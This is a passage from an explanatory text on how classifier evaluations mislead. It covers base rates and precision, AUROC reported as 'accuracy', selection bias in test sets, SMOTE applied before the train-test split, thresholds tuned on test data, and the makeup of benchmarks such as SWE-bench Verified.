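A developer who doesn't know how common positives will be in use can still report precision at several assumed prevalences. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes this for defences against deepfake fraud, where a criminal might use a synthetic video or voice to pose as a company's chief executive and ask an employee to transfer money. Most benchmarks test whether a detector can tell a synthetic clip from a real one. Ho and colleagues want to test whole interactions and count a defence as successful only when the victim does not carry out the harmful request.

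Two of their measures correspond to recall and specificity. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks that end without the harmful action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that go ahead without an unnecessary intervention, such as a warning or a demand for extra verification. They illustrate the effect of the base rate with 100,000 hypothetical interactions and an attack prevention rate of 90% throughout:

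| Attacks (base rate) | Attacks prevented | Benign pass-through rate | Legitimate interactions interrupted | Interruptions per attack prevented | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 99% | 990 | 1.1 | 47.6% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 99% | 999 | 11.1 | 8.3% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 99.9% | 100 | 1.1 | 47.4% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 9 | 99% | 1,000 | 111 | 0.9% |

A pass-through rate of 99% is a false positive rate of 1%, so the first two rows describe the same detector as the worked example above. At a base rate of 0.1%, it interrupts about eleven legitimate interactions for every attack it stops. The third row shows that when attacks become ten times rarer, the detector needs a false positive rate ten times lower to keep the same precision.

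These numbers were calculated rather than measured, as Ho and colleagues did not test a defence. For simplicity, they assumed that successful attacks never trigger an intervention. Some victims will ignore a correct warning, so the share of warnings that are correct could be somewhat higher than the table implies. Base rates are also hard to know in advance, so they ask for precision over a plausible range of base rates.

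Whether 8.3% is acceptable depends on how disruptive an interruption is. Calling back before a large transfer is a small inconvenience compared with losing the money, but blocking ordinary calls at that rate would make the phone useless. Ho and colleagues point out that a defence can also check only high-value moments, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Precision then rises even though the detector hasn't improved.

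### When "accuracy" is really an AUROC

A detector's AUROC would be the same at every base rate in that table, because it compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. That is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. The problem is worse when researchers or journalists call the AUROC "accuracy".

The best-known case is Kosinski and Wang's paper *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. Its summary reported that a classifier could distinguish gay from straight men in photographs with 91% accuracy, and Newsweek told readers that AI could tell whether someone was gay from one picture. The 91% is an AUROC from a version of the test with five photographs of each man. It means that the classifier gives the gay man the higher score in 91% of pairs made up of one gay man and one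 straight man, and nobody supplies such pairs outside a laboratory.

In a later note, Kosinski and Wang work out what the number means for 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. They count how many of the men with the highest scores really are gay, and their counts also determine recall and accuracy:

| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 93.0% |
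| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |

Critics objected that calling everyone straight would be 93% accurate, which is better than 91%, but the 91% is an AUROC, not an accuracy. Kosinski and Wang accept the critics' point and add that accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are so unequal. The classifier's accuracy depends on the threshold. It is above 93% when the classifier flags the top 10 or the top 30, and below 93% when it flags the top 100. As with Finley's tornado alarms, flagging cases raises accuracy only while more than half of the flags are right. These figures don't show how well the classifier would do on other people, because the photographs came from a dating website and all showed white Americans who described themselves as gay or straight.

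A classifier with an AUROC of 0.91 would usually have an accuracy below 91% on a test set split evenly between the two classes. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy on such a set is about 83%.

*KDnuggets' Accuracy Fallacy* lists more headlines of this kind, including 95% "accuracy" for predicting deaths in hospital and 84% to 92% for predicting suicide risk, all of which were AUROCs. Other headlines report real accuracies from artificially balanced test sets. A book on what makes a bestseller claimed that an algorithm could identify one with 80% accuracy, but half the books in the test set were bestsellers. Only one in 200 of the books the study covered was a bestseller. If the algorithm correctly classifies 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other books, its precision at that rate is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.199), so a manuscript it picks has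 just under a 2% chance of becoming a bestseller.

The article argues that researchers who do this are probably trying to mislead the press. That intent is hard to establish from the outside, and Kosinski and Wang describe the pair test openly in their note. The effect on a reader who sees only the headline is the same whatever the researchers intended.

### When a balanced test set is fair

Researchers have sound reasons to balance test sets. Collecting and processing cases costs money, and Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting features from the whole AndroZoo archive could take up to three years on their machines. If positives are rare, nearly all of that effort goes to negatives in a realistic test set.

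A test set with few positives gives an imprecise estimate of recall. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the test set has 1,000 cases. At a prevalence of 1%, only ten cases are positive, and the standard error of recall is 9.5 percentage points. If 500 of the 1,000 cases are positive, it falls to 1.3 points. The standard error of the false positive rate rises only from 0.32 to 0.44 points, because there are still 500 negatives.

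A balanced test set therefore does no harm if researchers report recall and the false positive rate, then use the formulas above to calculate precision at the prevalence they expect. Neither rate contains π. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the standard medical advice, which is to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test and expect precision to change with prevalence. Pendlebury and colleagues are stricter and say the malware share of a test set must match the real one. Their own experiments also support the milder rule. When they removed harmless apps from the test set at random, recall stayed constant and precision rose, as the formulas predict.

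However, the conversion needs a good estimate of the false positive rate, which takes many negatives. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 negatives, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, that rate would give a precision of only 13%. A perfect score on the negatives in a balanced test set of this size therefore cannot show that a detector for rare events is usable.

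The conversion also assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set are each a fair sample of those seen in use. This doesn't always hold. In medicine, specialist hospitals and family doctors see different kinds of patients, both sick and healthy, so the same test performs differently in each setting. This is known as the spectrum effect. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, one review of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

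In a recent example, *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors* pooled 96 studies and split them into low-prevalence studies, in which fewer than 21.1% of the tumours were cancers, and high-prevalence studies. One scoring system, the Risk of Malignancy Index, had a specificity of 94.8% and a sensitivity of 65.2% in the low-prevalence studies, compared with 89.9% and 70.6% in the high-prevalence studies. In a clinic where 10% of tumours are cancers, the low-prevalence rates give a precision of 58% and the high-prevalence rates give 44%. Only five low-prevalence studies covered this version of the index and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but prevalence had a clear effect on specificity across all the models.

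The error can go in either direction. Ho and colleagues warn that when testers deliberately make legitimate calls look suspicious, those calls will cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, so precision calculated from them will be too low. Negatives that are too easy to classify make precision too high.

A test set can give a misleading score even when its class mix is right. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two Android malware datasets that both follow the rules on class mix and time order. Over the same years, the Drebin detector's F1, averaged over different training years, was 0.86 on one dataset and 0.70 on the other. One difference between the datasets was that the first took its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate malware collection.

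They tested this possible cause with 10% malware in every test set. When both classes came from Google Play, Drebin's F1 was 0.776. When both came from other app markets, it was 0.658. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malware from the other markets, it rose to 0.899. That last classifier's F1 was only 0.082 when they tested it on harmless apps from the other markets and malware from Google Play, because it had mostly learned which market an app came from.

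## How does leaving out or favouring some examples raise a score?

Chow and colleagues' Android test sets had the right class mix, but the apps within each class were an unrepresentative sample of that class. Converting the scores to another prevalence can't correct this.

### Selection as a probability

Economists encountered this problem in wage data. A researcher who wants to know how schooling affects pay can record pay only for people who have jobs. *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables* (2016) explains that leaving everybody else out biases the answer because the missing wages would mostly have been low. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) gave a general account of the bias and a simple correction for regression models, and applied it to women's labour supply. The correction depends on estimating how likely each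 person was to end up in the sample.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the problem for classifiers. Each case has features *x*, the measurements given to the classifier, a label *y*, and a selection variable *s*, which is 1 if the case enters the data and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers see only the cases with *s* = 1. The effect of this selection depends on P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*), the probability that a case with those features and that label enters the data.

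| Selection depends on | Effect on the test set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither features nor label | None, apart from chance | A random draw from all cases |
| Features only | Some kinds of case are too common | Younger people are easier to recruit |
| Label only | The class mix changes | Half the test apps are malware, drawn at random from all malware |
| Features and label | The class mix and the difficulty of each class can both change | Patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers |

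If selection depends only on the label, every example in a class has the same chance of entering the test set, so recall and the false positive rate are right on average. If selection also depends on the features, the selected cases can be easier or harder than is typical for their class.

The size of the error has a simple formula. Suppose the positives come in several kinds, the classifier finds a share *r* of each kind, and a case of each kind enters the test set with probability *p*. Then, on average over many test sets,

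measured recall − true recall ≈ covariance of *p* and *r* / mean of *p*

with the covariance and the mean calculated over all positives. Recall comes out too high when the kinds that the classifier handles well are also the likelier ones to get in. Say that 80% of positives are typical and the classifier finds 95% of them, while 20% are ambiguous and it finds 60% of those. True recall is 88%. If the researchers keep every typical case and a quarter of the ambiguous ones, they will measure about 93%. If they drop all the ambiguous ones they will measure 95%, and nothing in the confusion matrix will look odd.

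Zadrozny proved that weighting can undo the bias if selection depends only on the features and every kind of case has some chance of being selected. Each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example, each remaining ambiguous case would count four times, and recall would return to 88%. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that the researchers left out altogether.

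Bias in the training data sometimes does little harm. Zadrozny trained several classifiers on census data to predict income, making people under 30 nine times as likely as others to enter the training set, and tested them on everybody. With more training data, logistic regression almost caught up with a version trained on a fair sample, while naive Bayes got worse. A biased test set is harder to work around because it gives a wrong score to any classifier that does better on some kinds of case than on others.

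### Security bugs without the ordinary commits

Several research groups have built classifiers that try to flag commits (sets of changes to a project's code) that introduce a security vulnerability, at the moment a developer makes them. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, point out that earlier studies tested these classifiers only on commits that introduced a vulnerability, as positives, and commits that fixed one, as negatives. Researchers chose these two kinds because they usually find a vulnerability through its documented fix and trace the faulty commit back from there, so they have both at hand. The developers of one early tool, VCCFinder, collected 170,860 commits but trained and tested on 1,258.

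Most commits neither introduce nor fix a vulnerability. In practice, nobody can filter them out beforehand, because telling which commits are harmless is the classifier's task. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gathered 1,081,882 commits from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, ordered them by date, and ran eight published methods with and without these ordinary commits. One method was too resource-intensive to run on Linux, so the Linux averages cover seven.

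| Test set | Positives | No-skill AUPRC | Average AUPRC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, introducing and fixing commits only | 922 of 2,613 (35%) | 0.353 | 0.805 | 0.853 |
| Linux, all commits | 922 of 157,961 (0.58%) | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.641 |
| FFmpeg, introducing and fixing commits only | 1,020 of 2,923 (35%) | 0.349 | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| FFmpeg, all commits | 1,020 of 40,701 (2.5%) | 0.025 | 0.091 | 0.738 |

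The no-skill figures come from the numbers of commits in the test sets. The Linux test set has about 1.8 safe commits per vulnerable one in the narrow setting and about 170 in the full one. Nguyen and colleagues report ratios of 0.88 and 217 for the Linux data (127 instead of 217 in another passage), which would put the no-skill AUPRC at 0.53 and 0.005. The 0.88 matches the Linux data as a whole, including the training commits.

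The average method's score fell 98%, from 0.805 to 0.016, partly because the no-skill level also fell. The average method scored 2.3 times the no-skill level on the narrow test set and 2.7 times on the full one. These ratios don't show that the methods performed as well on the full set, because the no-skill level on the narrow set was 0.353, so the highest possible score there was only 2.8 times that level. AUROC is a better guide here because it doesn't depend on the class mix, and it fell from 0.853 to 0.641.

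Some of that drop came from training. Two neural networks learned nothing from the full Linux training set and had an AUROC of 0.497, about the same as guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also trained the methods on introducing and fixing commits and then changed only the test set. The classifiers and the vulnerable commits were the same in both tests, but AUROC on Linux still fell from 0.853 to 0.681, so the ordinary commits must have been harder to tell apart from the vulnerable ones than the fixes were. One likely reason is that fixes tend to be short, since a method that looks only at the number of lines added had an AUROC of 0.699 in the narrow test and 0.591 in the full one.

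Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall in AUPRC from 0.805 to 0.017 mainly to the class mix rather than to harder negatives, and a rough calculation supports this. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.853 gives an AUPRC of about 0.77 when 35% of cases are positive, not far from the observed 0.805. With the same AUROC and 0.58% positives, AUPRC would be about 0.07. Lowering the AUROC to 0.681 as well, to reflect the harder negatives, gives about 0.013, close to the observed 0.017. The harder negatives therefore remove about four fifths of the AUPRC that remains after the class mix changes.

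CodeJIT, one of the eight methods, originally found 80% of vulnerable commits with a precision of 90%. On a roughly balanced test set, that implies a false positive rate of about 9%. With 170 safe commits per vulnerable one, the same detection and false positive rates give a precision of about 5%. Precision would be lower still because ordinary commits are harder to classify than fixes.

The narrow test also gave a misleading ranking of the methods. JITFine, a neural network, had the highest AUPRC on FFmpeg (0.959) and the second highest on Linux (0.885), but it was one of the two networks that learned nothing from the full Linux data. SimCom, which averages the predictions of a decision tree and a neural network, came first on the full data for both projects, though its AUPRC was only 0.134 on FFmpeg and 0.031 on Linux.

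The realistic scores may be a little too low, because Nguyen and colleagues count every commit without a known vulnerability as safe. They argue that a few wrong labels hardly matter among so many safe commits, which is true of the false positive rate but less so of precision. If the Linux test set contained 922 undiscovered vulnerabilities on top of the 922 known ones, only 0.6% of the negatives would be mislabelled, but there would be twice as many vulnerable commits to find, and some of the supposed false alarms would be correct.

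### Clear-cut patients and healthy controls

Medical researchers have studied this kind of selection for decades. The cheapest way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to try it on people whose disease is already confirmed and on a separate group of healthy people. This mostly leaves out the patients for whom a doctor would order the test. Those patients have early or mild disease, or another illness with similar symptoms, which makes them harder to classify.

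Lijmer, Mol and colleagues measured the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999) by comparing studies of the same tests that had different designs. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had an odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and tripling it to 48 is like raising both rates to about 87%.

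Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 studies. The largest inflation was in studies that combined severe cases with healthy controls, where the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high. Few studies had that design, however, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The evidence was firmer for a smaller inflation in studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn, where the odds ratio was 1.5 times as high, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.1. Both analyses compare different studies, so some of the gap may come from other differences between them.

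Image datasets can also favour easy cases by including clearer images. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that medical datasets can misstate how common a disease is and can also contain images of better quality than clinics produce. It derives a correction only for prevalence, and that correction cannot show how a classifier would do on blurred scans left out of the data.

### What a benchmark is made of

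The builders of a public benchmark choose which examples to include for everyone who uses it. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of the best-known collections, gives several examples. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, contains 630 speakers. Its makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or unusual speech, but left them off the published disc. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, started with training digits written by census employees and test digits written by high school students. They mixed the two before splitting them again, so an MNIST score doesn't measure how well a classifier performs on a new group of writers. Selection can also make a benchmark harder. In the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and similar breeds are difficult to tell apart.

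A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which for about two years was a standard test of how well AI models write software. It has 500 tasks, each taken from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the score is the share of tasks in which the model's code change passes the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The five projects with the most tasks supply over 80% of the total, and the five with the fewest supply about 8%.

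The overall score is the average of the project scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each. A model that improves by ten points only on Django gains nearly five points overall, while a model that improves by ten points on each of the five smallest projects gains 0.8. The overall score therefore largely measures skill at Django. Models have probably seen much of Django's code in training, because the project is well known and public.

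Human reviewers also affected how hard the tasks are. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500, removing those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Those were good reasons, but the remaining tasks are mostly small and clearly described. By the reviewers' estimates, an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Only three would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain add that some of the rejected tasks might have been solvable with more context, which engineers often have to rely on in their work.

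Model developers sometimes leave out further tasks. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9%, and noted that this score omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not pass reliably on OpenAI's computers. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of 477 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed every omitted task and 76.1% if it solved them all. Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week, scored 74.5%, and Anthropic stated that its own figures covered all 500 tasks while OpenAI's covered 477. GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points is much smaller than the 4.6-point difference between its lowest and highest possible scores, so we cannot tell from the reported scores which model did better.

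OpenAI did not pick the 23 tasks to suit GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published months earlier, omits the same ones, only two of which come from Django. That announcement also states that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would be 52.1% if the omitted tasks counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement lists the tasks but does not give the equivalent lower score.

The true effect was probably small. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons and estimates the effect on scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. GPT-5 Mini would get 59.8% instead of 59.9% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16, but at least one model had already solved 11 of them.

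SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the leading models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. OpenAI had already stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers judged 59.4% of these tasks to be flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the description never mentioned. In a separate check, every leading model could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which it must have seen in training.

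The 59.4% also comes from a selected sample. OpenAI audited the tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the share among all 500 tasks must be lower. It is still at least 16%, because the audit found 82 flawed tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%.

OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Broken tasks can raise or lower a score, because some tests reject correct work and others check so little that incomplete work passes.

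### Good reasons to leave cases out

Researchers often have to exclude cases, for example because experts disagree about a label, a program does not run, or processing everything would require too many resources. Nguyen and colleagues offer a useful test, which treats an exclusion as harmless if it uses only information available when the classifier has to decide. They dropped commits that only merged other commits, changed only spaces or comments, or touched no C or C++ code. A tool could skip those commits automatically, so the remaining ones are its real workload.

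Excluding cases with uncertain labels fails this test. When a new app arrives, nobody knows yet whether antivirus engines will disagree about it, so a phone can't set it aside as Pendlebury and colleagues did with their ambiguous apps. A paper that drops such cases should report how many there were and how the classifier handles them, such as the share it flags. It can also score them twice, once counting them all as positive and once as negative.

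A lack of processing time is easier to deal with. If researchers can't process every negative, they can draw a random sample of them, which in Zadrozny's terms is selection that depends on the label alone. They then have to state the share of each class they kept, so that readers can convert precision to the real class mix. Dropping whatever takes longest to process saves even more time, but it selects on the features, because it removes large or complicated cases.

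Readers can work out the worst case for accuracy, recall or any other score that is a share of cases. If a classifier is tested on a share *k* of the relevant cases and gets a share *a* of those right, its score on all of them is between *ka* and *ka* + (1 − *k*). A classifier that is 95% accurate after its developers exclude 13% of cases could be anywhere from 82.7% to 95.7% accurate on the full set. To calculate this range, readers need to know how many cases were excluded. For recall or specificity, they need the number excluded from each class.

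Readers also need to know when the authors decided which cases to exclude. If they decided after seeing which cases the classifier got wrong, the cases it got right were more likely to be selected, and this is the covariance that inflates recall in the formula above. Fixing the exclusion rule in advance, publishing a list of omitted cases, and reporting scores for competing methods on the same cases all make such selection harder to do unnoticed.

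## How do corrections for class imbalance inflate results?

Researchers can also accidentally distort a test set while correcting for class imbalance. A classifier trained on few positives tends to call almost everything negative, because that keeps its errors low. To correct this, researchers give positives more weight in training, lower the decision threshold, or resample the training data by copying, generating or dropping examples to change the class mix. All three methods are legitimate, but threshold changes and resampling inflate scores if they use the test cases in any way.

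### How SMOTE works

The best-known resampling method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite it. SMOTE invents new positives as follows:

1. Take a real positive, described by a list of numbers *x*.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other positives and pick one of them, *y*, at random.
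3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add a new positive at *x* + λ(*y* − *x*), a point on the straight line between the two.
5. Repeat until there are enough positives, often as many as there are negatives.

If *x* is a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150, *y* is aged 64 with 160, and λ is 0.1, the invented patient is almost a copy of *x*, aged 60.4 with a blood pressure of 151.

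### SMOTE before the split

Suppose a study has 100 patients, 10 of them sick. The researchers use SMOTE to generate 80 synthetic sick patients, so that each class has 90, and only then put a random fifth of the 180 cases in the test set.

Each invented patient has two real "parents", and each parent has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. About 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the invented patients in the training data therefore have at least one parent in the test set. Each real sick patient is, on average, a parent of 16 of the 80 invented patients, and about 13 of those 16 end up in the training data. A real sick patient in the test set thus has about 13 close relatives in the training data, all labelled "sick", while a healthy patient has none. A classifier can score very well by copying the label of the most similar training case, without learning anything about the disease.

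The class mix of the test set changes too. It now has about 18 sick and 18 healthy patients, and about 16 of the sick ones are synthetic. Always answering "sick" gets an F1 of 0.667 instead of 0.182. The F1 of a classifier with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate would rise from 0.48 to 0.71. Researchers who split first and then resample both parts avoid the near-copies, but the changed class mix still inflates their scores.

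The correct order is to split first and resample only the training data. The test set then has 20 patients, about two of them sick, so the estimate of recall is very noisy, but resampling doesn't inflate it.

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) used pure noise to measure the effect of the near-copies. They generated 10,000 points with five random values each and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The test AUROC was 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split, 0.48 when it was applied after the split, and 0.49 without SMOTE. AUROC doesn't depend on the class mix, so the whole gain came from the synthetic points.

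### Predicting preterm birth

Vandewiele and colleagues suspected the same mistake in published research on preterm birth. The studies used a public set of 300 electrical recordings of the uterus, one per pregnancy, of which 38 ended in a preterm birth. They found 24 machine learning studies, many with near-perfect scores, and judged only three to be sound. Eleven had apparently oversampled before splitting the data. Eight had tested on a subset of the recordings without justifying it, and two had cut recordings into segments, which can put pieces of the same recording in both the training and test sets. So the problem in the 21 doubtful studies was not always leakage, the use of test set information in training.

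They re-implemented the eleven studies that had apparently oversampled too early. Seven of these had reported an AUROC (ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE):

| Classifier and resampling method | Published AUROC | Re-run, resampling before the split | Re-run, resampling after the split | Re-run, no resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
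| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Random forest, ADASYN | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.519 | 0.484 |

The published scores average 0.95 and the corrected ones 0.55. With only 38 preterm births, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.05, so most of the corrected scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Resampling after the split raised the score in every case, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, far too little to explain the published results.

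Vandewiele and colleagues worked from published descriptions, so their results are indirect evidence of what the original researchers did. But they filled in missing details as favourably as they could, and came close to the published scores only when they resampled before splitting the data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses the same studies to show that such flaws can be detected from published scores, without re-implementing anything.

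The three sound studies had modest results. One reported 89% accuracy on a subset where always predicting a term birth scores 86%, and another reported an AUROC of 0.60.

### Customers who leave

Papers on the Telco benchmark often report accuracies of 95% to 99% at predicting which customers will leave ("churn"). The benchmark is a table of 7,043 customers of a fictional telecoms company, 26.5% of whom left. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, trained ten kinds of classifier on 15 random splits, with the steps in both the right and the wrong order, and corrected for imbalance with either SMOTE or class weights.

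| Correction | Order | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Split first | 76.8% | 0.579 |
| SMOTE | SMOTE first | 84.0% | 0.839 |
| Class weights | Split first | 76.6% | 0.570 |
| Class weights | Split last | 76.7% | 0.572 |

In Roy's experiments, the wrong order raised F1 by 0.13 and accuracy by 3.66 points on average, with accuracy gains ranging from 0.96 points for logistic regression to 4.82 for a neural network. Both averages understate the effect of SMOTE, because half of the runs used class weights, which add no cases and so create no near-copies. With SMOTE alone, accuracy rose by 7.3 points and F1 by 0.26. Roy also found that 36.6% of the invented training customers had a parent in the test set, close to the 36% predicted above.

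The changed class mix explains roughly 0.10 of the 0.26 gain in F1, and the near-copies explain the rest. The correct SMOTE scores imply a recall of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 17%. On a test set with equal classes, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.68 and an accuracy of 71%, so the changed class mix alone would have lowered accuracy.

Leakage also changed which classifier looked best. Logistic regression had the highest F1 of the ten when Roy split the data first (0.629) and the lowest when SMOTE came first (0.780). The neural network's F1 rose twice as much, from 0.523 to 0.825, presumably because a more flexible model can make more use of near-copies. In two other churn datasets, applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 0.13 and 0.31, while applying class weights before the split made practically no difference.

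None of these results reaches 99%. The best-known result on the benchmark, 99.01%, comes from a study that used SMOTE-ENN, and Roy did not reproduce it or claim to explain it. SMOTE-ENN also deletes cases whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to another class. Running it before splitting the data would remove hard cases from the test set, which is the same selection problem and could raise accuracy much further.

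### Migraine subtypes

Two papers reported accuracies from 88% to 99.7% at telling apart seven migraine subtypes in a dataset of 400 patients, but they applied SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets. In *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) rebuilt the eight classifiers and tested them without this leakage. The best had a macro F1 of 0.803, and the average was 0.731.

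They warn that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. The most common subtype has 247 patients, so a model that always predicts it would be 62% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.11. Part of the fall from 99.7% to 0.803 therefore comes from the stricter measure, but the comparison can't show how much. The evidence that SMOTE didn't help is clearer. When applied correctly, it lowered macro F1 for six of the eight classifiers, and the average fell to 0.685.

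The paper's own improvements should also be read with care. The macro-average F1 of its best new classifier rose from 0.845 to 0.896 when the researchers merged two subtypes of hemiplegic migraine, which they justify on clinical grounds. Those subtypes had the lowest F1 scores, 0.57 and 0.66, and after the merger the average counts them as one class instead of two. That change in counting alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

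They also propose a new way of generating synthetic patients and report that it raises the average macro F1 from 0.801 to 0.862. To get 0.862, they picked the best of three settings for each classifier based on the same scores they report. With the same setting for every classifier, the average is between 0.841 and 0.845.

### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Choosing among several options by their test scores inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. The decision threshold is especially easy to choose this way, since changing it requires no retraining.

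Suppose a test set has ten cases, one of them positive, and a classifier gives them random scores. The best no-skill F1 is 0.182, from flagging every case. Now suppose the researchers try every threshold on the test set and report the best F1. If the positive case has the *k*-th highest score, the best threshold flags the top *k* cases, which gives an F1 of 2/(*k* + 1). Every *k* from 1 to 10 is equally likely, so the reported F1 averages 0.40, more than double the no-skill score. The effect shrinks as the number of positives grows, but imbalanced test sets often contain few of them.

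The remedy is to choose the threshold on a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, and then apply it unchanged to the test set. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, did this by trying 99 thresholds on validation data for each classifier.

The same rule applies to any other setting. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies of resampling and related methods that Intharah and colleagues examined, the researchers chose the new method's settings, or the amount of resampling, by looking at results on the evaluation data. The share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. In one study, the researchers chose their own method's settings from 294 combinations and SMOTE's from two, which gave their method far more chances to score well by luck.

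### Why one dataset is not enough

Even an experiment without leakage can support a misleading claim if it uses a single dataset. Musayev began with a widely used dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold gave 0.859, and adding SMOTE gave 0.838. A paper using only this dataset could have concluded that random forests need no correction for imbalance.

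Musayev then ran the same procedure on 45 other tasks, training 2,025 classifiers in all. The table gives the average change in F1 compared with the default threshold and no correction:

| Classifier | Threshold tuning, fraud data | Threshold tuning, 45 tasks | SMOTE and threshold tuning, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.045 | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.057 | +0.036 |
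| Neural network | +0.015 | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | −0.002 | +0.101 | +0.092 |

Threshold tuning didn't help the random forest on the fraud data, but on the 45 tasks it helped the random forest more than any other classifier. Musayev also reports that SMOTE, which hurt the random forest on the fraud data, helped across the 45 tasks. However, the last column combines SMOTE with threshold tuning, and for three of the four classifiers the combination did worse than tuning alone. Only the neural network clearly benefited from SMOTE itself.

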